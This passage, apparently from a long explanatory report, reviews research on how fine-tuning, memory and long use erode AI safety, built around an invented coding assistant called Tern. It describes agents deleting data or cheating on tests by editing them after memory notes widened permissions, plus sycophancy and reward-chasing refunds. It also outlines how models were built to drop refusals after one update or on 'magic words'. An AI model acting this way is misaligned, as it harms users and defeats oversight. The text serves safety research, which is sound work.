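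An invented two-layer network with one weight in each layer shows the effect. The input is 1, the output is 1 and the correct output is 0.9, so the error is 0.1. With squared error and a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.001 times the second weight, and the second weight falls by 0.001 times the first.

| First weight | Second weight | Output before the step | Output after the step |
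|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | −9.000 |

An update with the same example and step size hardly changes the first network, corrects the second almost exactly and ruins the third. Before the update, a tester who could only enter inputs and read outputs would have found no difference between the three.

In this small example, *A* is a single number and can only make the reaction stronger or weaker. With more hidden units, it can also direct the reaction at a chosen input. For a training example *x* with error *e*, the output for some other input *x*₀ after the step is

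*f*⁺(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀) − *αe*[(*x*·*x*₀)*W*₂*M*⁻¹*W*₂ᵀ + (*W*₁*x*)ᵀ*M*(*W*₁*x*₀)] + *α*²*e*²*f*(*x*)(*x*·*x*₀),

where *M* = *A*ᵀ*A*. Before the step *M* has no effect on any output, and after it *M* affects the part in square brackets. Bakman and colleagues show that, outside a few degenerate cases, somebody who is free to choose *M* can give *f*⁺(*x*₀) any value, including a forbidden one.

It follows that for any forbidden set *O* and any update set *V*, however harmless, a robust model can have a twin that behaves identically today but breaks a rule after one step on *V*. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs, so it gives both models the same result and can't certify that a model is robust, even with unlimited queries.

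The theorem shows that fragile twins exist, but not that they are common or that ordinary training would ever find one. The proof also covers a simplified case, in which squared error measures the mistakes and the step changes only the last two layers. Testers still have two options. They can examine the weights, where the imbalance between 100 and 0.01 is obvious in the toy example but would be harder to spot among billions of weights. Or they can apply the planned update to a copy and test the copy, as an update gate does before an update reaches users. This requires having the actual update and repeating the test for each later one.

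A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden pairs a model can hide until one step activates them has no upper limit, and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to output random strings only after an update. They varied the rank of its LoRA adapter, which sets how many extra weights the training can use. Between ranks 2 and 16, the number of strings the model could hide rose roughly in a straight line. They conclude that larger models can hide more, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the size of an adapter on a single small model.

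### Models built to fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile language models from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to reduce the sum of two errors. The first measured how far the current model was from refusing harmful requests. The second measured how far the model was from complying with harmful requests after one training step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. This produced a model that refuses harmful requests before the step and complies with them afterward. An exact calculation would have required second derivatives, which take too much computation for a model of this size, so the researchers left them out.

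They then tested the models on AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions that they had not used in training. Another model judged each response, and the score is the share it judged safe. The table gives the scores before and after a single step on different harmless data. Dolly is another collection of general instructions.

| Data for the single step | Llama, original | Llama, fragile | Mistral, original | Mistral, fragile |
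|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a company choosing between them by this score would have picked the wrong one. After the update, the fragile models answered safely about half the time on two other sets of harmful requests.

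The method also worked for honesty and privacy. The researchers trained the fragile Llama to give false answers after the step, which cut its accuracy on trivia questions from 0.549 to 0.062. In the privacy test, both fragile models were supposed to have forgotten facts about fictitious authors, and they revealed none of these facts before the step but all of them afterward.

An update on maths problems, which look very different from Alpaca, mostly failed to set off the trap. The results above are for a step size of 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻³ also worked, but at 10⁻⁵ the researchers could not build a working trap. The Llama they trained for that step size scored only 0.54 on AdvBench before the update and 0.53 after it, so an ordinary test would have caught it straight away.

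Bakman and colleagues created this fragility on purpose and do not claim that standard training produces it. They call whether it ever arises naturally "an important open question". Their original models are some evidence that it does not, since a single harmless step hardly changed the original Llama and lowered the original Mistral's AdvBench score by at most 0.066. They also acknowledge that the fragile language models, unlike the twins in the proof, do not behave exactly like the originals, so a thorough enough test could in principle tell them apart. They reply that an attacker can add any known test to the training data.

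For now, the result matters most to companies that fine-tune models downloaded from sources they don't fully trust. If Tern's maker trained the model itself, nobody had a reason to plant such a trap, and ordinary fine-tuning is the more realistic concern.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Models that nobody has tampered with can also lose their refusals, although it usually takes more than one step. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of its responses with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8%.

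Besides this attack, the same paper covers fine-tuning by customers with no bad intentions. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, which Qi and colleagues treat as harmless, the share of harmful requests that got the worst kind of response rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B. The Dolly dataset had a slightly smaller effect on both models. Safety declined more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the decline worse. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of response to about 20% of the requests.

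Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* with somewhat newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests answered from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. A version of Llama trained on about 10,000 refusals answered none of the harmful requests before the update and 59.6% afterwards.

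A careful developer would have noticed the damage to Llama and not released it, because its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the same update. The researchers went through the examples five times with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Qi and colleagues had described as more aggressive than the official recommendation for Llama 2. Qwen is more worrying because its knowledge score fell by less than five points while its refusals mostly disappeared.

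The training method made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of training all the weights, 100 examples did little damage to most versions, and the ordinary Llama and Qwen answered slightly fewer harmful requests than before. But with 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests and Qwen 9.1%. Choosing the data carefully helped less. Earlier work had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples that change the weights in ways that conflict with the safety training, so the researchers selected 100 examples with as little of this conflict as possible. This reduced the damage in most cases, but every version of Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

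The lost refusals were easy to restore. After an update on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%, and after 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 were enough. Even without more training, starting the response with "I'm sorry" cut the share from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. This suggests that the updated model still distinguishes harmful requests from others and that the update disrupted the step from recognition to refusal. Guo and colleagues call this step routing and locate it in the last layers. In one test, they copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the updated one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal over compliance. This is weaker evidence than the quick recovery, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word anyway.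 The quick recovery also fits one explanation listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response.

For Tern's maker, this means a failure after an update may be easy to fix, provided somebody runs the test. Even then, the test might miss harmful behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with three "magic words" attached and 100 refusals of requests without them. The resulting model gave the worst kind of response to 4.2% of requests without the words and 63.3% of requests with them.

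### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the finding and later work. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce it.

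*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. That model is about nine times the size of the ones that Guo and colleagues tested, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models.

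The same researchers tried a repair that doesn't change the weights. While the fine-tuned model answered, they pushed its internal activity in a direction that corresponds to honesty in the original model. Misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the version of the method. Honesty rose above its original level, so a company that checked only the honesty score would have thought the problem was solved, even though more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned. Other work tries to prevent the problem during fine-tuning by penalizing outputs that move too far from the original model's.

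It may also be possible to predict where the damage will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question. A model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is consistent with Bakman and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to testers who can't look inside the model. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broader damage, but they found no strong example.

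Insecure code and bad medical advice are not benign data, even if the developer means no harm. But a system that learns from use could pick them up without anyone choosing them. Hurried programmers sometimes accept insecure suggestions, and Tern's nightly procedure would then train on those suggestions. Tern's data would also contain plenty of good code, so the rates from datasets full of bad advice are a poor guide to what would happen.

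### Updates that a model writes for itself

In the examples so far, people chose the training data. SEAL, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2025, has a language model write its own training notes and then updates the model's weights by training on them. According to a 2026 opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, a model with one billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to more than 70%. In another test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes by GPT-4.1.

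The columnist, a technology lawyer, writes that a model seems more likely to lose its safety training the more its weights change after release. The column gives no measurements for this, but the LoRA results of Guo and colleagues are consistent with it, since training on 5,000 examples did far more damage than training on 100. Better puzzle scores don't show that a model still refuses as it did before, because a model can improve at a task while losing behaviour that the task doesn't require.

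Self-written updates make training data harder to check. When a company chooses the data, its staff can read the examples before the update and look for insecure code or bad advice. With a method like SEAL, they would have to read notes that a model produces continually, perhaps separately for every customer. The results with Alpaca suggest that the company would still have to test the updated model even if staff read everything, because the Alpaca examples that weakened refusals look harmless.

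### How often benign updates cause serious change

Some change is almost certain after an update, since all five updates that Sheng and Lu examined produced negative flips on all six benchmarks. Serious loss of safety is less consistent. The table shows results for models that nobody had prepared to fail and for training data without harmful requests. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. Requests and graders differed between studies, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

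| Source | Model | Update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakman and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | One step on 32 examples | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | One pass through Alpaca, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% |
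| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | One pass through Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |

In these experiments, a single small step had almost no effect, while full fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals every time. The effect of LoRA fell in between and depended on the amount of data. Serious change is therefore common under conditions that a customer or a small company could easily create.

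These results don't show how often large developers' updates to their own products make a model less safe. The researchers were looking for the effect, mostly used small open models, and in the main experiments left safety examples out of the training data. A large developer can add such examples, repeat the safety training afterwards and discard a checkpoint that fails its tests. To estimate how often an update with a serious regression is still released, somebody would need results from the same safety tests before and after each update in a long series, including those the company rejected.

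The LoRA results also matter for a system that learns a little at a time. If Tern trained on 100 accepted suggestions a night, it would reach 5,000 after 50 nights. The comparison is rough, because Guo and colleagues trained on their 5,000 examples together. But their Llama would have passed a refusal test after the first 100 examples, with a better score than before training, and after 5,000 it answered nearly half of the harmful requests. A company that tested Tern after the first night and found no harm would have little evidence about how it would behave after the fiftieth.

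## How memory and long use change behaviour while the weights stay fixed

Tern's behaviour had already changed by June, although its weights were still those of the April checkpoint. A one-line note in one programmer's account could make it delete production data without asking.

### How stored text reaches the model

Apart from its weights, a chatbot's model normally has only the text in its context window to work from, so the surrounding software has to put any memory there. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest arrangement, which many chatbots use. Software extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, after each message in ChatGPT and at the end of each session in Claude. When a new session starts, it adds the whole list to the standing instructions. If *M* is the list and *q* is the user's request, the model receives

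*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*],

where ‖ means "followed by". The weights are the same for everybody, but *M* isn't, so two people who type the same *q* send the model different inputs.

A long list of stored items may not fit, or may distract the model, so some systems pick out only the items that resemble the request. Other agents read and write plain text files with no selection step. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent platform OpenClaw as an example. An agent can also save a skill after a task, as a written procedure or a small program, and the software offers it again when a similar task comes up. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights receives the correct sequence of actions after each task it fails, as it might from an expert's review.

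When Tern's programmer opens the session about the production database, the model therefore reads the company's instructions, then "User does not want confirmation before deleting", then the request. Nothing in that text shows that the user had been talking about temporary files.

### A permission that spreads to other tasks

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this situation in *The Memory Trap*. An agent was given one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the agent a simulated task with much higher stakes. Each of these tasks contained a problem that the agent would find if it looked around or ran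 an optional check, so acting straight away counted as unsafe.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes had about as much effect on everyday tasks. The notes also made the agents skip safety checks that would not have interrupted the user. The researchers put a hidden problem in every task and chose tasks that the permission did not cover, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

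Liang and colleagues separate two reasons an agent might act on a note when the original conversation doesn't justify acting without asking. Either the note's wording covers the situation, so the note was too broad, or it doesn't, and the agent stretched a note that was accurate. Suppose 80% of the programmer's deletions involve temporary files, and Tern should ask about the other 20%. A note that limits the permission to temporary files causes no harm if Tern follows it exactly, but if the note omits that limit, Tern will wrongly delete without asking in the other 20% of cases even when it follows the note exactly.

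In the experiment, 93% of 599 notes went beyond what the user had permitted, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale of how much a permission covers. One note read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)". Saving the conversation word for word avoids overbroad notes, but transcripts alone still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, so the agents were also exceeding permissions whose limits they could read.

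### Learned procedures

The same thing happens with skills. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions. The code was correct and locked, so the agents were right to change the tests, and they wrote that down as a procedure. They then worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. Some models are evidently much better than others at applying a procedure only where it is appropriate.

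In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This result is equally bad for a tester whatever the cause, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the strategies themselves and how much from putting any long text about coding in front of a harmful request.

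They also studied agents that keep a record of which actions earned good ratings. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers wrote the past experiences by hand and then asked the agent a new question. In one case, the record showed good ratings for reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them.

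In a longer run, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and answered ten test questions every ten rounds. It stayed stable for 50 rounds but had become much less safe by round 60. Between those two tests, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A company that tested this agent after round 50 would have approved it just before it became less safe.

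Agents can also behave unsafely when they reuse programs they have saved. Shao and colleagues asked agents to unpack an archive into a folder, a harmless task for which an agent might write a small tool. The next task involved an archive that could contain a file path designed to write outside the folder. Across 25 such pairs of tasks, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, either because the saved tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. An agent that wrote a new tool each time might have made some of the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how much reuse increased the rate of unsafe behaviour.

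An agent's workflow can change too. An automatic procedure started with a single request to Qwen2.5-72B and searched for the workflow that did best on programming problems. It settled on making three independent attempts and then selecting one. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed programs, which were often more harmful when the request was harmful.

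### Agreement with a familiar user

Memory also affects how a model judges a user's work or behaviour. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people, mostly American students, use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, asking it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models the chat history, or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal conflicts that strangers had described on Reddit. They counted how often a model failed to point out that the person asking had done anything wrong.

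Memory profiles raised this measure of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose with the full conversations but not with the profiles, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The increase didn't always depend on facts about the user, since Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user.

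The failure rates in *PersistBench* are much higher. Half of the 18 models gave in to a user's stored belief in at least 97.8% of cases, and half let a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life distort the answer in at least 53%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 59% of the first kind of case and 4% of the second. Pulipaka and colleagues built the cases by searching for combinations of memories and questions that were likely to make models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. The rates are therefore poor estimates of everyday behaviour, though they are good for comparing models.

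Notes saved from earlier conversations can make a model too lenient or too critical. Liang and colleagues had users ask for kindness after a painful event, and the resulting notes made Sonnet 4.6 prefer the user's weaker poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without memory. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, and with notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Two users could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same argument from the same weights.

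### Long conversations

Behaviour can also change within a single session, without any stored memory. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when somebody first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company described this as parts of the safety training degrading. The weights stay the same, but the thousands of words now in the context also influence the answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose a similar explanation for agents with large memories. They call it attention dilution, meaning that safety instructions lose influence as the amount of other text grows.

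A model's beliefs can change as context accumulates, even when nobody is trying to persuade it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes deliberate persuasion from context that builds up through ordinary reading or research, and it compares both what a model states and which actions it chooses. A tester who only asks for the model's opinion could miss a change in its actions.

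Long conversations are easier to test than months of memory, and OpenAI has since worked on them. In October 2025 it claimed its updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell how many unsafe responses remain, and OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself.

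The 2026 update also uses memory to make the system safer. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of worrying remarks, which ChatGPT can read in later conversations for a limited time. A question about medicines that looks harmless on its own may be alarming given what the user wrote a few days earlier. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Testing such a system with empty memory could therefore make it look less safe than it is for the users who most need protection.

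### Why tests with an empty memory miss this

Evaluators usually start from a blank account, so they test the model's response to *q* but not to [*M* ‖ *q*]. In the permission experiments, that test would have found an unsafe action in fewer than 1% of runs.

Testers could fill the account with memories before running the tests, but they could cover only a small share of the possibilities. If Tern could store just 20 different notes about a user, each either present or absent, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible memories. Running 3,000 deletion tasks on each would take more than 3 billion runs. Testers would have to choose a few typical memories and also test several lengths of history. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared how well five memory systems served six users, and the ranking changed as the histories grew. A company that chose a system after the shorter history might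 have picked one that did worse later.

A harder problem is making the memories realistic. The 2026 LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses an argument by Alex Mallen. Testers may be able to produce a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but real memories form causal chains over months. In June, Tern notes that the programmer dislikes questions. In July it therefore reorganises a folder without asking, and she builds a new script around the result. In August the script fails, she tells Tern how to fix it, and Tern saves her fix as a procedure. The August note makes sense only because of what Tern did in July and how she reacted. Testers would have to simulate Tern, the programmer and her project for three months to produce that note realistically, and then do the same for many other kinds of user.

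The post describes two alternatives. A company could regularly test copies of systems already in use, which would be expensive, or test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. The post expresses cautious optimism about the second option, as long as the memory is text and can't move the system very far from the version the company tested.

### Notes that people can read and delete

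That optimism rests on two properties of text memory. It is legible, so a person or a filtering program can read what the agent has stored, and a filter can check only what the agent kept instead of everything it saw. It can also be bounded. With fixed weights, deleting every note returns Tern to the system the testers examined, provided nothing else has changed. Weight updates usually have neither property. They can accumulate until the model is arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint, and people can't tell from the weights which habit changed. Not all memory has the advantages of text, because a system could store internal activity that people can't easily read.

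Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act, and they conclude that checking the text alone isn't enough. A harmful result can also come from notes that are individually fine. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an office assistant that had processed two authorised emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. Its memory summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

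Filtering has a drawback too, since the model can fail to use memories it needs. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories that closely resembled the question. At their strictest setting, leakage from unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the share of questions on which the model failed to use a memory it needed rose from 20% to 97%, which nearly defeats the purpose of having a memory. Using a second model to choose the memories preserved more of the benefit but hardly reduced sycophancy.

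A less drastic fix is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, this raised the refusal rate for harmful code from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Developers may not stay with text. According to the post, legible memory may be good enough to automate most office work. The post also quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI inventing whole new fields of knowledge would have to update its weights, because no context window could hold centuries of new ideas. If he is right, the most capable systems will be the least legible. Another disadvantage of text is that an agent can copy a file of notes to another agent far more easily than a set of weights.

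### Measuring a behavioural trajectory

Nobody can retest every user's system after every change, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing samples of the path a system takes as it changes. A system's behavioural profile is what it can do and tends to do at one point on that path. Evaluators would map which profiles a system can reach and how likely each one is, and forecast how a particular user's system will change.

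Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long sequences of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some sequences would follow a script. In others, simulated users would react to the system, or the system would choose its own next task. At intervals, the evaluators would pause learning while they ran ordinary tests, so that the tests stayed out of the system's memory, and then let learning continue.

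In this invented example, Tern has three simulated users. Ana mentions once that she would like fewer questions. Ben complains about questions every few days. Chloe does the same at first, but then loses an important file in session 20 and tells Tern to always ask. After 10, 50 and 100 sessions, the testers pause the saving of new memories and give each user's copy the same 200 deletion tasks. The table shows how often Tern deletes without asking.

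| User | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions | After 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Ben | 1% | 8% | 31% |
| Chloe | 1% | 0% | 0% |

After ten sessions, the three copies look the same. After 100, their average failure rate is 11%, which is not close to the rate of any one copy. Chloe's zero failures in 200 tasks only show that the failure rate is probably below about 1.5%.

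The testers can now train a monitor, a program that forecasts later behaviour. Each training example combines the system's state at one measurement, the sessions that followed and the result of a later measurement. For Ben, one example pairs his notes after session 10 and his next 40 sessions with the 8% measured after session 50. Another pairs his notes after session 50 and his next 50 sessions with the 31% measured after session 100. A third pairs his notes after session 10 and his next 90 sessions with the same 31%. Three users give nine examples. A usable monitor would need far more, and the testers would also have to check it on users who were not in the training data.

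A monitor that used only past rates would predict too low a figure. Ben's rate rose by 7 points in 40 sessions, so a straight line predicts about 17% after session 100, roughly half the true figure. A better monitor would have to use the notes themselves, for instance by learning that several general permissions together have more effect than one. After release, it could flag real accounts that resemble Ben's after session 50, when his rate is still 8%. It would also have to predict what Ben will do next, which depends partly on what Tern does.

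### Sensitivity and stable end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues spend much of their paper on two reasons this might fail. Both come from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule.

A monitor assumes that similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. In a chaotic system they don't. A small difference *δ*(0) grows roughly as

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*(0)e^(*λt*),

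where the constant *λ*, called a Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference between two copies of Tern doubles every ten sessions. An error of 0.1 percentage points in measuring the starting state then grows to 10 points after about 66 sessions. Measuring ten times more precisely extends this to only about 100 sessions, because each tenfold gain in precision buys the same 33 extra sessions. Weather forecasts run into this limit even though meteorologists know the governing equations well. For Tern, the small difference might be whether the memory feature happened to save one impatient remark.

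The other obstacle is that a system can have several attractors, stable states it settles into depending on where it starts. Tern might have two, each maintained by ordinary use. In one, it asks before deleting, the user gets used to answering, and new notes describe the user as careful. In the other, it has stopped asking, the user has forgotten that it ever did, and each uneventful deletion adds another note about working fast. If tests with 300 simulated users all end in the careful state, the testers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such users would end up elsewhere. With a million similar customers, up to 10,000 copies could still be careless.

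Chaos and multiple attractors can each occur without the other, and randomness in the model's responses removes neither problem. Both are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of nearly identical copies that drift apart exponentially would be evidence of chaos, and one copy that settles into a different long-term pattern of behaviour would reveal another attractor. Ruling out either problem would require knowing every state the system could reach.

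It is unclear how serious this is for current products, and the evidence is mixed. In the customer-service run by Shao and colleagues, one refund seems to have changed everything that followed. But nobody ran a second copy without the refund, and the agent might have learned the same lesson a week later. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the experiences in an agent's memory and found that the accumulated content mattered more than the order. This is mildly encouraging, because a strongly chaotic system should also be sensitive to order. However, their histories did not respond to the agent, so the experiment left out the feedback between user and system that could make small differences grow.

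### Replies to critics

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only experiments can settle whether every general-purpose system that learns will have these problems, and that developers could choose designs that are easier to forecast. In a contractive design, each update brings two copies closer together if they have the same experience. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or have it stop learning when the monitor can no longer track it. This position is reasonable, although by the paper's own argument experiments can't prove that the problems are absent. The paper also doesn't discuss a drawback of contraction, which is that as early differences fade, the system loses what made each user's history distinctive.

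They answer the objection that existing output filters are enough by arguing that filters will still catch plainly harmful text but may miss new abilities and habits, or detect them too late. The permission experiments support this argument, since an agent that sends a payment without checking the account produces no offensive text for a filter to block.

The proposal has a similar aim to the red-teaming and testing of fine-tuned versions that developers already do, so some may find nothing new in it. But the paper points out that current practice ignores what a system will experience after release. It also rejects running a full set of tests after every learning step, the approach used for systems that learn a few well-defined tasks, because a general assistant learns separately from each of its users.

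### Partial implementations

The paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues is a proposal and reports no experiment. Several groups have built parts of the proposed system, but nobody appears to have published a complete implementation with reactive simulated users, repeated measurement and a monitor that forecasts behaviour many sessions ahead.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues come closest. They first warn that the simplest method, watching a system and counting its failures, can mislead. An email agent committed more and more violations as it worked through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. But an agent without memory did too, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

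They therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the memory. For each length *ℓ*, they built the memory from the first *ℓ* interactions and made it read-only. They also put every question to a copy without memory. A failure counted only if the copy with memory gave an unsafe answer, the other copy gave a safe one, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory. The rate *q*(*ℓ*) is the share of questions that produced such a failure. It tended to rise with *ℓ* for office assistants and for agents that work with a user's files and passwords, although nobody had attacked either kind. The size of the increase varied considerably between memory designs.

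They also trained a monitor that looks at the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in one test and 98.4% in another. Those figures leave out false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every request would score 100%. The trained monitor's task is also easier than the one Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind, because it predicts the next answer rather than the system's behaviour 50 sessions later.

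Longer histories are becoming available for such work. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces AgingBench, which follows agents through 50 to 200 sessions. The paper also covers a case that the examples with Tern left out, in which a company replaces the model but keeps the user's memories. If Ben's notes pass to a new version of Tern, tests of that version with an empty memory won't describe the system he will be using, and neither will measurements of the old version with his notes.

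## Versioning: knowing which system was tested

Ben's upgraded Tern would be called Tern 2 regardless of which notes it had inherited. A version name is supposed to let people match a test result to the system they are using. If the testers report that Tern 2 asked for confirmation in all 3,000 tasks, a customer who sees the name "Tern 2" will assume that the result applies to their system. That assumption is correct only if the name always refers to the same behaviour, and most version names guarantee much less than that.

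### Hashes, snapshots and aliases

The strictest identifier is a file hash, a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in Tern's file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the file in use matches the hash in the test report, the weights are the same for all practical purposes.

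A mismatch is less informative, because the hash changes both when a company saves the same weights in another file format, which doesn't affect behaviour, and when it fine-tunes away the model's refusals. Only somebody who has the file can compute its hash, so the method suits models that anyone can download. A customer who uses Tern over the internet has to trust the company.

Such customers mostly rely on model names. A snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should keep the same weights, while the developer can redirect an alias, such as gpt-4o, from one snapshot to the next. OpenAI's reply to a request included the dated name, so a customer who checked could see which snapshot produced the reply. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT, and developers had no fixed snapshot of that version to use instead.

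A product's name often stays the same when the model behind it changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in its API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, but kept the name. Tests run the week before and the week after therefore appear to describe the same system.

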